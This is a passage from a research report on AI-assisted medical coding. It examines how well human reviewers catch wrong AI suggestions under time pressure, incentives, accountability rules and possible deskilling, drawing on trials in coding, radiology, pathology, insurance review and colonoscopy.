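The trial closest to ordinary working conditions took place at a medical center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, between October and December 2024. Dai and colleagues enrolled 11 certified coders, one of whom withdrew, and rotated them weekly between coding by hand and coding with one of three models. The coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model they were using. The software timed each record from when the coder activated the coding screen until they clicked "save."

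Across 10,688 discharge summaries, coders were faster with every model than without one. The researchers built the system themselves, as in the New Taipei, Chinese and Scandinavian tests. The paper describes the work as routine and mentions no output target.

The time saving is hard to interpret because the share of records coded with AI rose during the trial. Three of the four working arrangements used AI, so an even rotation would have put about 75% of records through it every month. The actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Because most of the manual coding happened early and most of the assisted coding happened late, anything else that made coders faster over those months would look like an effect of the AI.

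Suppose, for example, that the AI was useless, coders handled the same number of records each month, and the average record took 20 minutes in October, 19 in November and 18 in December for unrelated reasons. Given the actual uptake each month, assisted records would still average about 50 seconds faster than manual ones, because a larger share of them came from the later months. Coders may also have used the tool more often for easy records, if the system gave them the choice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the main analysis didn't adjust for the week and that their estimates aren't fully free of such effects. They also had to stop the rotation early because the hospital was moving to a new version of the codes.

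The results for individual models add to the doubt. The weakest model, a neural network called HAN, had an F1 of 0.222 when the researchers scored it against the coders' final codes on the trial records. About two-thirds of its codes were wrong, and it missed five of every six codes the coders assigned. Coders were still faster with HAN than without AI. PubMedGPT-2, with an F1 of 0.528, saved more time than BioMistral, which scored 0.754.

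Several things could explain how a model this poor saved time. If coders got faster over the autumn for unrelated reasons, the results for all three models would look better alike. The screen may also have helped. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier deployment at the same hospital, in which coders saw a checklist of suggested codes with confidence scores and could have the software highlight key terms in the record. A highlighted term can lead a coder to the right passage even if the suggested code is wrong.

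HAN may also have worked better in the trial than its score suggests. It had scored 0.524 on the hospital's records from early 2023. HAN's score fell by about 0.30 between the researchers' internal test records and the trial records, while no other model scored on both fell by more than 0.14. A drop that large could mean something went wrong with the version they scored.

The coders may have finished sooner because they searched less. HAN's lists were about half as long as the coders' own. A coder who only edited such a short list would save time but leave real diagnoses off the record. The trial's scores can't rule this out, because they were calculated using the coders' final codes as the correct answers.

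For the same reason, the paper's statement that AI reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy" has little support. The main text compares the accuracy of the models with each other, but not that of assisted and manual coding. That comparison would require independently recoding a sample of each.

The rotation makes it possible to estimate how strongly the suggestions influenced the coders, by comparing how often each model's codes matched the coders' final codes in weeks when the coders saw them and in weeks when they didn't. If 34% of HAN's codes matched when hidden and 50% when visible, the 16-point difference would be a rough measure of its influence, provided that the records were similar. The main text gives only combined scores. Some of the influence would be useful, such as a reminder of a diagnosis that the coder would have missed, so someone would still have to recode a sample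 to learn how much of it made the coding worse.

### What coders thought of the suggestions

Uptake was 91%, which suggests that the Kaohsiung coders were willing to use the tool, or at least that they used it when scheduled to. The hospital had prepared them for the change. They had used the same screen without AI since February 2023, the researchers had revised it in response to the coders' comments, and the department's leaders backed the project. The coder who withdrew was close to retirement and didn't want to change how they worked.

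The coders also gave 1,947 satisfaction ratings during the trial. BioMistral got the largest share of positive ratings, followed by PubMedGPT-2 and then HAN. This ranking matches the models' accuracy rather than the time they saved, and the coders didn't know which model they were rating, so it is weak evidence that they were paying attention to the suggestions. But noticing that HAN was usually wrong is much easier than noticing one bad code on an otherwise good list, which is what a hospital that buys good software needs its coders to do.

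Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than their seniors, although the researchers had expected newer coders to take to the technology more readily. They suggest that experienced coders can use the AI's answers to check their own, while junior coders are unsure how to judge the AI's answers. The trial had only ten coders, so one or two unhappy people could account for the whole difference. If the difference is real, it contrasts with the Chinese test, in which the least experienced coders gained the most accuracy. Coders may be right more often with a tool and still dislike having to approve codes they can't check.

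The other trials provide little evidence on satisfaction. Five of the eight New Taipei coders said they would be willing to use the system at work. Easy-ICD's users rated the suggestions on only 55 of 150 notes. The suggestions averaged 4 stars out of 5 on long notes and 3.7 on short ones.

The difficulty of recruiting coders for Easy-ICD may be more informative than its ratings. Some coders told Chomutare and colleagues that they worried AI would take their jobs, and project staff thought some people saw the study as a test of how well they did their normal work. The researchers say those who took part were probably more confident and more interested in new technology than the average coder, and that some may have been in charge of coding where they worked. Such volunteers would probably catch a larger share of errors than coders in an ordinary department.

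### The catch rates still in the data

The Cleveland, New Taipei, Chinese and Scandinavian researchers all had the software's suggestions, the coders' final codes and a reference standard for the same records, which is all they would need to calculate a catch rate and a false rejection rate.

Some of the samples may be large enough to give a useful estimate of how often coders catch wrong suggestions. MKE-Coder's accuracy on its developers' test records was 74%. At that rate, with only one suggestion per record, 100 records would contain about 26 wrong suggestions, and four coders would have made about 104 decisions about them. These decisions aren't independent, since all four coders faced the same errors, but a catch rate of 30% would still be easy to tell from one of 90%. The New Taipei test is much smaller, with 40 assisted codings.

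Even these figures would only show how coders perform in a test. None of the published accounts mentions an output target, and none of the researchers compared coders' accuracy at different workloads or planted wrong suggestions to see who would accept them, as experimenters have done with other professions. The trials therefore don't show whether a coder with a full queue and a quota would catch a plausible but wrong suggestion.

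| Trial | Speed with AI | Accuracy of final codes | Catch rate | Quota | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic, 12 coders | 22% less time | No loss found | Not reported | None mentioned | Healthcare Innovation; ACDIS |
| New Taipei City, 8 coders | No significant change | Median F1 up from 0.832 to 0.922, on different notes | Not reported | None mentioned | Chen and colleagues |
| China, 4 coders | 34% to 37% faster | Up 8.65% for novices and 3.35% for intermediate coders | Not reported | None mentioned | *MKE-Coder* |
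| Norway and Sweden, 15 participants | 46% less time on long notes, none saved on short ones | Up from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, neither significant | Not reported | None | Chomutare and colleagues |
| Kaohsiung, 10 coders | Faster with all three models | Assisted and manual coding not compared | Not reported | None mentioned | Dai and colleagues |

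## What time pressure and incentives do to error catching

None of the coding trials in the previous section varied the coders' workload or pay. Research on how pressure affects error catching has mostly studied other reviewers, such as radiologists, pathologists, recruiters and people hired online for an hour. The results apply to coders only by inference, which is stronger for some tasks than for others. A coder can usually settle whether a code is right by taking the time to read the record, while a radiologist can see a whole image at once and still be unsure what it shows.

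### What wrong suggestions do to experts

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

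| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the society that published the study. The last column gives the minimum catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one doesn't count as correct.

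If these rates hold across the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. Approving every suggestion from the fake AI would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying the figures to practice because the readings had no consequences and the 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. The second objection is weaker in coding, where CODEXA got about 35% of its suggestions wrong on complex admissions. A bigger problem is that the drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because a right suggestion helps a radiologist who would otherwise have been unsure.

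The radiologists chose from a fixed list with a machine's answer on the screen, which is much like accepting a suggested code. But a coder who doubts the answer can look in the patient's record for the sentence that settles it, and a radiologist can't. Coders who check should therefore do better than these radiologists, but we have no reason to expect the same of coders who don't.

A newer mammography study examined what happens when a commercial AI tool misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On cancers the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less.

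When the tool wrongly marked healthy cases as suspicious, however, the readers did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. In coding terms, the readers resisted commission errors but made many more omission errors. The sample is small, and every reader worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. Still, the result is a warning about codes the software never suggests, like the one for the hip patient's fall. A coder who sees a list of other codes may be less likely to look for it than a coder who starts from a blank screen.

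Reviewers don't always defer to machines more than to people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers, who see a first opinion and can overturn it. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice hurt physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Seeing an answer may therefore affect reviewers more than who or what produced it. This fits the experience of statistical offices, where checkers left other clerks' wrong codes unchanged long before any software suggested codes.

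### Reading against the clock

The closest study of time pressure among medical experts is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Its 28 participants, almost all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once without AI and again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model, so the model's mistakes were real. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen.

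Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, a participant who had been correct without assistance switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, a correct prediction led a participant to fix a mistake.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the pathologists accepted the AI's errors. Some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without AI, since people who repeat an estimate after two weeks don't always give the same answer.

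Such switches were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 among the 280 estimates made under a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. But a study of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 12%.

The switches appeared to do more damage under the countdown, where the wrong answers were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be due to chance.

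The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each participant moved toward the AI's prediction, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.017). More experienced participants moved less.

Relying on the AI was a reasonable strategy overall. Under the countdown, the average estimate was 12.2 points from the truth with AI and 15.3 points without it. A hurried reviewer who follows good software can produce better work than a hurried person working alone and still be poor at catching the software's errors.

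The participants were practicing experts, which makes the study more comparable to coding than most, but the task is less similar. A pathologist can form an impression of an image in ten seconds, while a coder who skips a consultation note learns nothing from it. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown.

A time limit can make people hurry more than it requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 American online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, but for a third of the reviews they had to finish within 30 seconds to be paid.

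Participants took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and about 30 without it, so most could have met the limit at or near their normal pace. Accuracy fell slightly under the limit. When the AI explained its advice in writing, the limit made participants worse both at keeping their own right answers and at accepting right corrections. One participant wrote that during the timed reviews they "ended up relying on the AI's decision."

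People are right only about 55% of the time when they try to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how coders would do. Coders may rush in the same way, though. A coder with a target of two records an hour may aim for two and a half to be safe, and so give up more checking time than the target requires.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. This may be because consulting a machine saves time in some tasks and adds time in others. In coding, accepting a suggestion takes about half as long as working out the code by hand, according to 3M's logs, so time pressure should make coders more likely to accept suggestions.

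A simple model gives a rough idea of what lost minutes could cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a record contains an error and it takes a reviewer κ minutes on average to find it, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

catch rate = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

Lijo uses five minutes as an example value for κ, which nobody has measured for coders. In the earlier example based on the University of Toledo's inpatient records, the software left 6.6 spare minutes per record at a target of two records an hour, 2.7 minutes at 2.3, and none at 2.56. If κ were five minutes and the coder checked only in those spare minutes, using all of them, the catch rate would be 73%, 42% and zero. In this example, a modest increase in the target, from 2 to 2.3 records an hour, removes more than two-fifths of the catches.

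### Why people miss rare errors

Even without time pressure, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. A similar effect occurs in visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people looking for a target in cluttered pictures missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

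People who seldom find a target stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms. Haste may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that many misses in an easy search task disappeared when people could take back their last answer.

The effect also occurs among professionals. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over several months, much as a coding department might seed errors. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, but 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer. This is a good reason to distrust catch rates from tests that contain a high proportion of errors.

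Checking codes differs slightly from searching a picture, because the screen already shows the coder each suggestion that might be wrong. But a coder who has approved 50 good lists in a row has the same reason to expect the next one to be good.

It can even be sensible to check less. In Lijo's model, a reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of the errors that checking would catch. Let *q* be the share of records with an error, *R* the minutes it takes to fix one, and *c* the cost in minutes if nobody catches it. Checking is worthwhile only when *q* is above a threshold,

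*q*₀ = κ/(*c* − *R*)

and the best checking time above the threshold is

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*₀)

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for a reviewer who knows the true error rate:

| Records with an error | Best checking time per record | Catch rate | Errors left per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 8.5 |
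| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 5 |

When the software's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the finished records don't improve, and the only gain is saved time. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove negligence, but a hospital that buys better software hoping for cleaner claims could be disappointed.

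The table also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the harm an error does, including harm to other people. A coder who counted only a tenth of that harm, or 60 minutes, would have a threshold of 10% and would not check any of the records in the last five rows. A reviewer who thinks the software is ten times more accurate than it is will look faster on the clock and, if they still check at all, let through ten times as many errors.

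Lijo tested parts of the model only on an AI reviewer, which checked figures in short business briefs, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about people. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

The human evidence comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone, which could be checked against test scores. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which they had.

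Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the poorer one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who could improve on the poorer AI's advice when they paid attention.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which careful reading always gives the right answer but takes effort, so a recruiter reads carefully only when the AI leaves enough doubt. If the effort equals 10% of the reward for a right decision, the recruiter checks applicants who, given the AI's signal, have a 10 to 90% chance of being good, and follows the AI on the rest. A better AI puts more applicants outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer of them. Total accuracy can therefore fall as the AI improves, then rise again as it approaches perfection.

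This experiment is one of the most similar to coding. The reviewers were professionals who read documents, saw a recommendation and had a financial reason to be right. But a résumé is much shorter than an inpatient record, and few coders know exactly how good their software is. The result means that a department should measure its catch rate again after a software update instead of assuming that better suggestions lead to better claims. It doesn't justify buying worse software, since a hospital would also have to correct the extra mistakes.

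### Paying people to check

If checking costs effort, employers could pay for it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a person who cares only about the payoff will accept an AI's answer without solving the problem. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* the person's own chance if they do the work. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and doing the work costs effort worth λ. The person accepts the AI's answer if

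*p* ≥ *h* − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a coder who does the work would be right 90% of the time, values the effort it takes at 10 cents, and gains $1 more from a right answer than a wrong one. The coder will accept suggestions from any software that is right at least 80% of the time. If the software is right less than 90% of the time, doing the work would give better results, but at that rate of pay the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. The coder accepts the suggestions for that reason, not out of carelessness or too much trust in the software.

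Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy on 180 people who identified objects in 30 distorted photographs. All three groups could earn at most £1.80:

| Group | Pay for a right answer | Bonus for solving it alone and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every photograph |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI had low confidence |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the final answers. The fixed bonus led people to put earning the bonus ahead of finding the best answer. A coding manager could easily make the same mistake by paying a bonus for every code entered by hand, which would reward coders for retyping suggestions they could have accepted.

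The photographs are very different from medical records, because anyone can name what they show in a few seconds. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is closer because its participants had to check text against evidence. Online workers judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. Some groups could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% right. The comparison covers sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

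The bonus slowed people down but barely changed their accuracy. Without AI help, they were right 67.3% of the time with normal pay and 68.9% with the bonus. With search results and selected evidence from the AI, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One sign of better checking came from people who worked without the fact-checker's help. On sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong, they scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (*p* = 0.049). But when the screen showed the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, people still repeated its mistakes, with or without the bonus. Jain and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research, in which higher pay reduced overreliance.

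The reward may have failed for reasons other than its size. A bonus for reaching 80% gives little encouragement to someone who expects to score 65% or is safely at 90%. Hospitals' 95% accuracy standard has the same weakness. The participants also weren't trained fact-checkers, so they may not have known how to catch more errors even if they tried harder.

Penalties had a similar effect on the hotel review task. In one condition, Haduong and Smith paid the usual 50 cents for each right answer but deducted 80 cents for each wrong one. People spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort doesn't help much on that task, but it would often help coders, because the missing detail is usually somewhere in the record.

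*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) compares one project's review process before and after it added bonuses and random audits. Before the change, reviewers checked about 1,000 submitted items for flat pay. Afterward, it was less common for one reviewer to catch a flaw that the other had missed. This drop would happen if both reviewers worked harder, but it could also happen if both missed more flaws. The items in the two periods may have differed, and the work wasn't clearly a review of AI suggestions.

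If coders are paid for each error they find, the reward has to rise as errors become rarer. The invented coder from earlier makes $0.50 a minute, so a three-minute check costs $1.50 in lost fees. Suppose the check always finds an error if there is one. If 10% of records contain an error, a reward of $15 per error covers the cost. If the software improves until only 1% do, the reward has to be $150.

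In recent theoretical work summarized in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as the AI they oversee becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), also theoretical, makes the same point and proposes tying bonuses to random audits. In its main model, a worker's effort depends on the audit rate multiplied by the bonus, so effort doesn't fall as the AI's errors get rarer. The evidence for this is a simulation, in which workers still did some checking when they responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the model assumed. Real coders may respond in ways the simulation didn't include.

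### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability can reduce errors and costs less than financial incentives. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

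The mammogram study's lead author, Thomas Dratsch, also suggests in RSNA's press release that readers who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias, but the study didn't test this.

The students' task was very different from medical coding, and they did it only once. Coders are already audited for accuracy, but many are also measured on speed. The experiment supports holding coders accountable for accuracy, but it doesn't show that this would offset the effect of a throughput target.

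Accountability also can't help someone who doesn't recognize the mistake. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't keep the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning.

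### Fast approvals at two American insurers

The best-known workplace cases involve health insurance decisions, not coding. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and flagged claims where the two didn't match under the company's rules. Doctors then signed denials for the flagged claims in batches.

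Cigna called the reporting incomplete. It said PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care.

Those replies concern the software and its purpose, not whether the doctors checked its output. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors can have caught almost none of the software's wrong flags, however many there were. The software works from the codes on the claim, so a coder who approves a wrong diagnosis code could cause a denial that the insurer's doctor then approves just as quickly.

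Managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, pressed staff to agree with an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' actual stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

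Scoring employees on how closely they match a prediction can be worse for error catching than a throughput target. Employees who have to work fast can still correct the mistakes they happen to notice, but a score based on matching gives them a reason to leave even those alone. Coding managers create a milder version of the same incentive when they treat low agreement with the software as poor performance.

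Patients or their families sued both companies in 2023. In early 2025, federal judges dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead, including a claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. The suit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against the denials. Even if true, that figure can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have the strongest cases. Measuring the error rate would require reviewers who couldn't see the algorithm's prediction to check a random sample of all the decisions.

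## Whether reviewers lose the skill that review depends on

Time and incentives help only if the coder can tell that a code is wrong. Coders have traditionally learned to do that by coding records from scratch, and software that suggests codes takes away much of that practice. This could lead to *deskilling*, in which people who work with automation lose the ability to do a task unaided or never acquire it. If that happens, coders could catch a smaller share of errors even when they have plenty of time to check.

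### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer hiring for it

Practiced coders may get worse at coding unaided, and new coders may never become good at it. Hospitals may also redefine the job so that they no longer hire or pay for people who can code a record from scratch, even if no individual coder has become less able. Each of these processes would leave different evidence:

| Process | Evidence that would show it |
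|---|---|
| Practiced coders lose skill | After a period with the software, coders do worse on unaided records than they did before, while colleagues who kept coding by hand do not |
| New coders never acquire it | Coders who trained with suggestions do worse unaided than coders with equal experience who trained without them |
| Employers stop asking for it | Job advertisements, pay scales, courses and staffing records show less demand for unaided coding |

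Coders' accuracy while using the software can't show whether they have lost skill, because good suggestions can make up for what they no longer know.

Writers on deskilling often don't distinguish between these processes. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026), an opinion article about doctors, first defines deskilling as a reduction in the skill a task requires, which is a change in the job. It then describes deskilling as a gradual erosion of clinical reasoning, which is a change in the person. A hospital needs to know which process is occurring, because a refresher course might restore a practiced coder's skill but can't restore skill that a new coder never learned.

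### What the evidence on coders covers

No published study appears to have tested coders' unaided accuracy after a period of using the software. The Kaohsiung trial could have begun to test this, since its coders alternated between assisted and manual weeks. Recoding manual records from the start and end of the trial would have shown whether unaided accuracy changed, although the trial lasted only 13 weeks and the coders did little manual work toward the end.

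Researchers have written much more about how coders' jobs change than about whether coders lose skill. In *Computer-assisted clinical coding*, Campbell and Giadresco (2020) reviewed 38 articles, dissertations and case studies from 2006 to 2017. They concluded that coders should see the software as an opportunity to develop their skills and move into new roles as "clinical coding editors" and "clinical coding analysts." This is a forecast about careers, and the material they reviewed predates today's language models.

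*An Introduction to Computer-Assisted Coding* (2021), from the Canadian professional body CHIMA, describes the new roles in more detail. An editor verifies the software's codes and asks doctors about unclear notes, while an analyst monitors the quality of the data. Both roles rely on knowledge that coders already have. But the tasks CHIMA says the software takes away include "reviewing the entire patient chart" to look for other conditions. That is how a coder would find the hip patient's fall from the ladder, so editors may get less of the practice that good editing requires.

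CHIMA repeats a claim from Campbell and Giadresco's review that the software narrows the gap in skill and knowledge between new and experienced coders. The gap could narrow because beginners learn faster, because experienced coders get worse, or because everyone's finished codes look more like the software's. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing coders without the software's suggestions.

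Workforce surveys measure experience, pay and duties, not skill. AAPC's *2023 Medical Coding and Billing Salary Report* (2023), which covers 2022, has the most detailed pay figures. Holders of AAPC's basic coding credential earned about $46,000 in their first year and about $75,000 after 30 years. Holders of its auditing credential earned 23% more than holders of the basic one, though they may also have had more experience. So employers still seemed willing to pay for skill in 2022. In AHIMA's *Health Information Workforce Shortages Persist as AI Shows Promise* (2023), 66% of health information professionals reported persistent staff shortages over the previous two years.

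Newer surveys suggest that coders' duties are widening. *Navigating Change* (2025), from the American training company Libman Education, announced a survey with more than 1,600 responses, mostly from highly experienced coders and others who work closely with the codes. Its topics included their growing skills in auditing and in handling denied insurance claims. The *2026 Coding Salary Survey Report* (2026), from the trade publisher HCPro, also describes an experienced, aging workforce whose duties increasingly go beyond assigning codes.

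Such surveys can't show whether employers are hiring fewer beginners or whether beginners don't answer. If the samples are representative, though, many of today's reviewers learned to code before software did much of the work. They could catch a larger share of errors than the people who replace them.

New coders are probably at greater risk than experienced ones. Chavis (2025), in *The New Look of Coder Education*, reports that American coders can often be ready for a job in less than a year, so they must learn much of the skill at work. If the software is already in use on their first day, they may never have to find a code without it.

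### What happened to doctors' detection rates in colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of deskilling from medical AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

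When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward. The difference of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose over those months, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

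The increase in workload may be smaller than it looks. The count covers diagnostic colonoscopies, and Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022. The centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so some of the extra work may have replaced screening. But the study has no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths, so it can't rule out haste.

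The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centers introduced AI. But no adjustment can account for differences the centers didn't record, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early rates were partly luck.

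The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. The same increase would raise the 22.4% rate without AI to about 27%, not far from the 25.3% observed. The figures therefore roughly fit a simpler explanation, in which the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped about as much as usual. They also fit a real loss of skill that affected doctors whether or not they were using AI.

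Later work found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Polish study used a different measure, so the rates below are comparable only within each row.

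| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

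The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their rate in the last phase was 36.3%, but the gain over the first phase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The two phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors might be expected to improve with that much extra practice. The lack of improvement could mean that the AI held back their learning, or that they had already reached a plateau, since all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and there was no comparison group that trained without AI.

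*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while it was in use. It leaves open the effect on unaided performance after training, which it identifies as the priority for future research. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced, but ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

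The Polish result is a reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't prove that skill loss happens. Sánchez similarly classes the finding as a "signal," a label for results from single studies or from designs open to other explanations.

The inference to coders is even weaker, because a coder who forgets a rule can look it up, whereas a doctor can't look up how to notice a faint growth. But changed habits could do as much harm in coding as lost knowledge. A coder who has learned to wait for the software to highlight text could miss an unhighlighted mention of a ladder in the record, even if they still know every code for a fall.

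### From typing to editing: medical transcription

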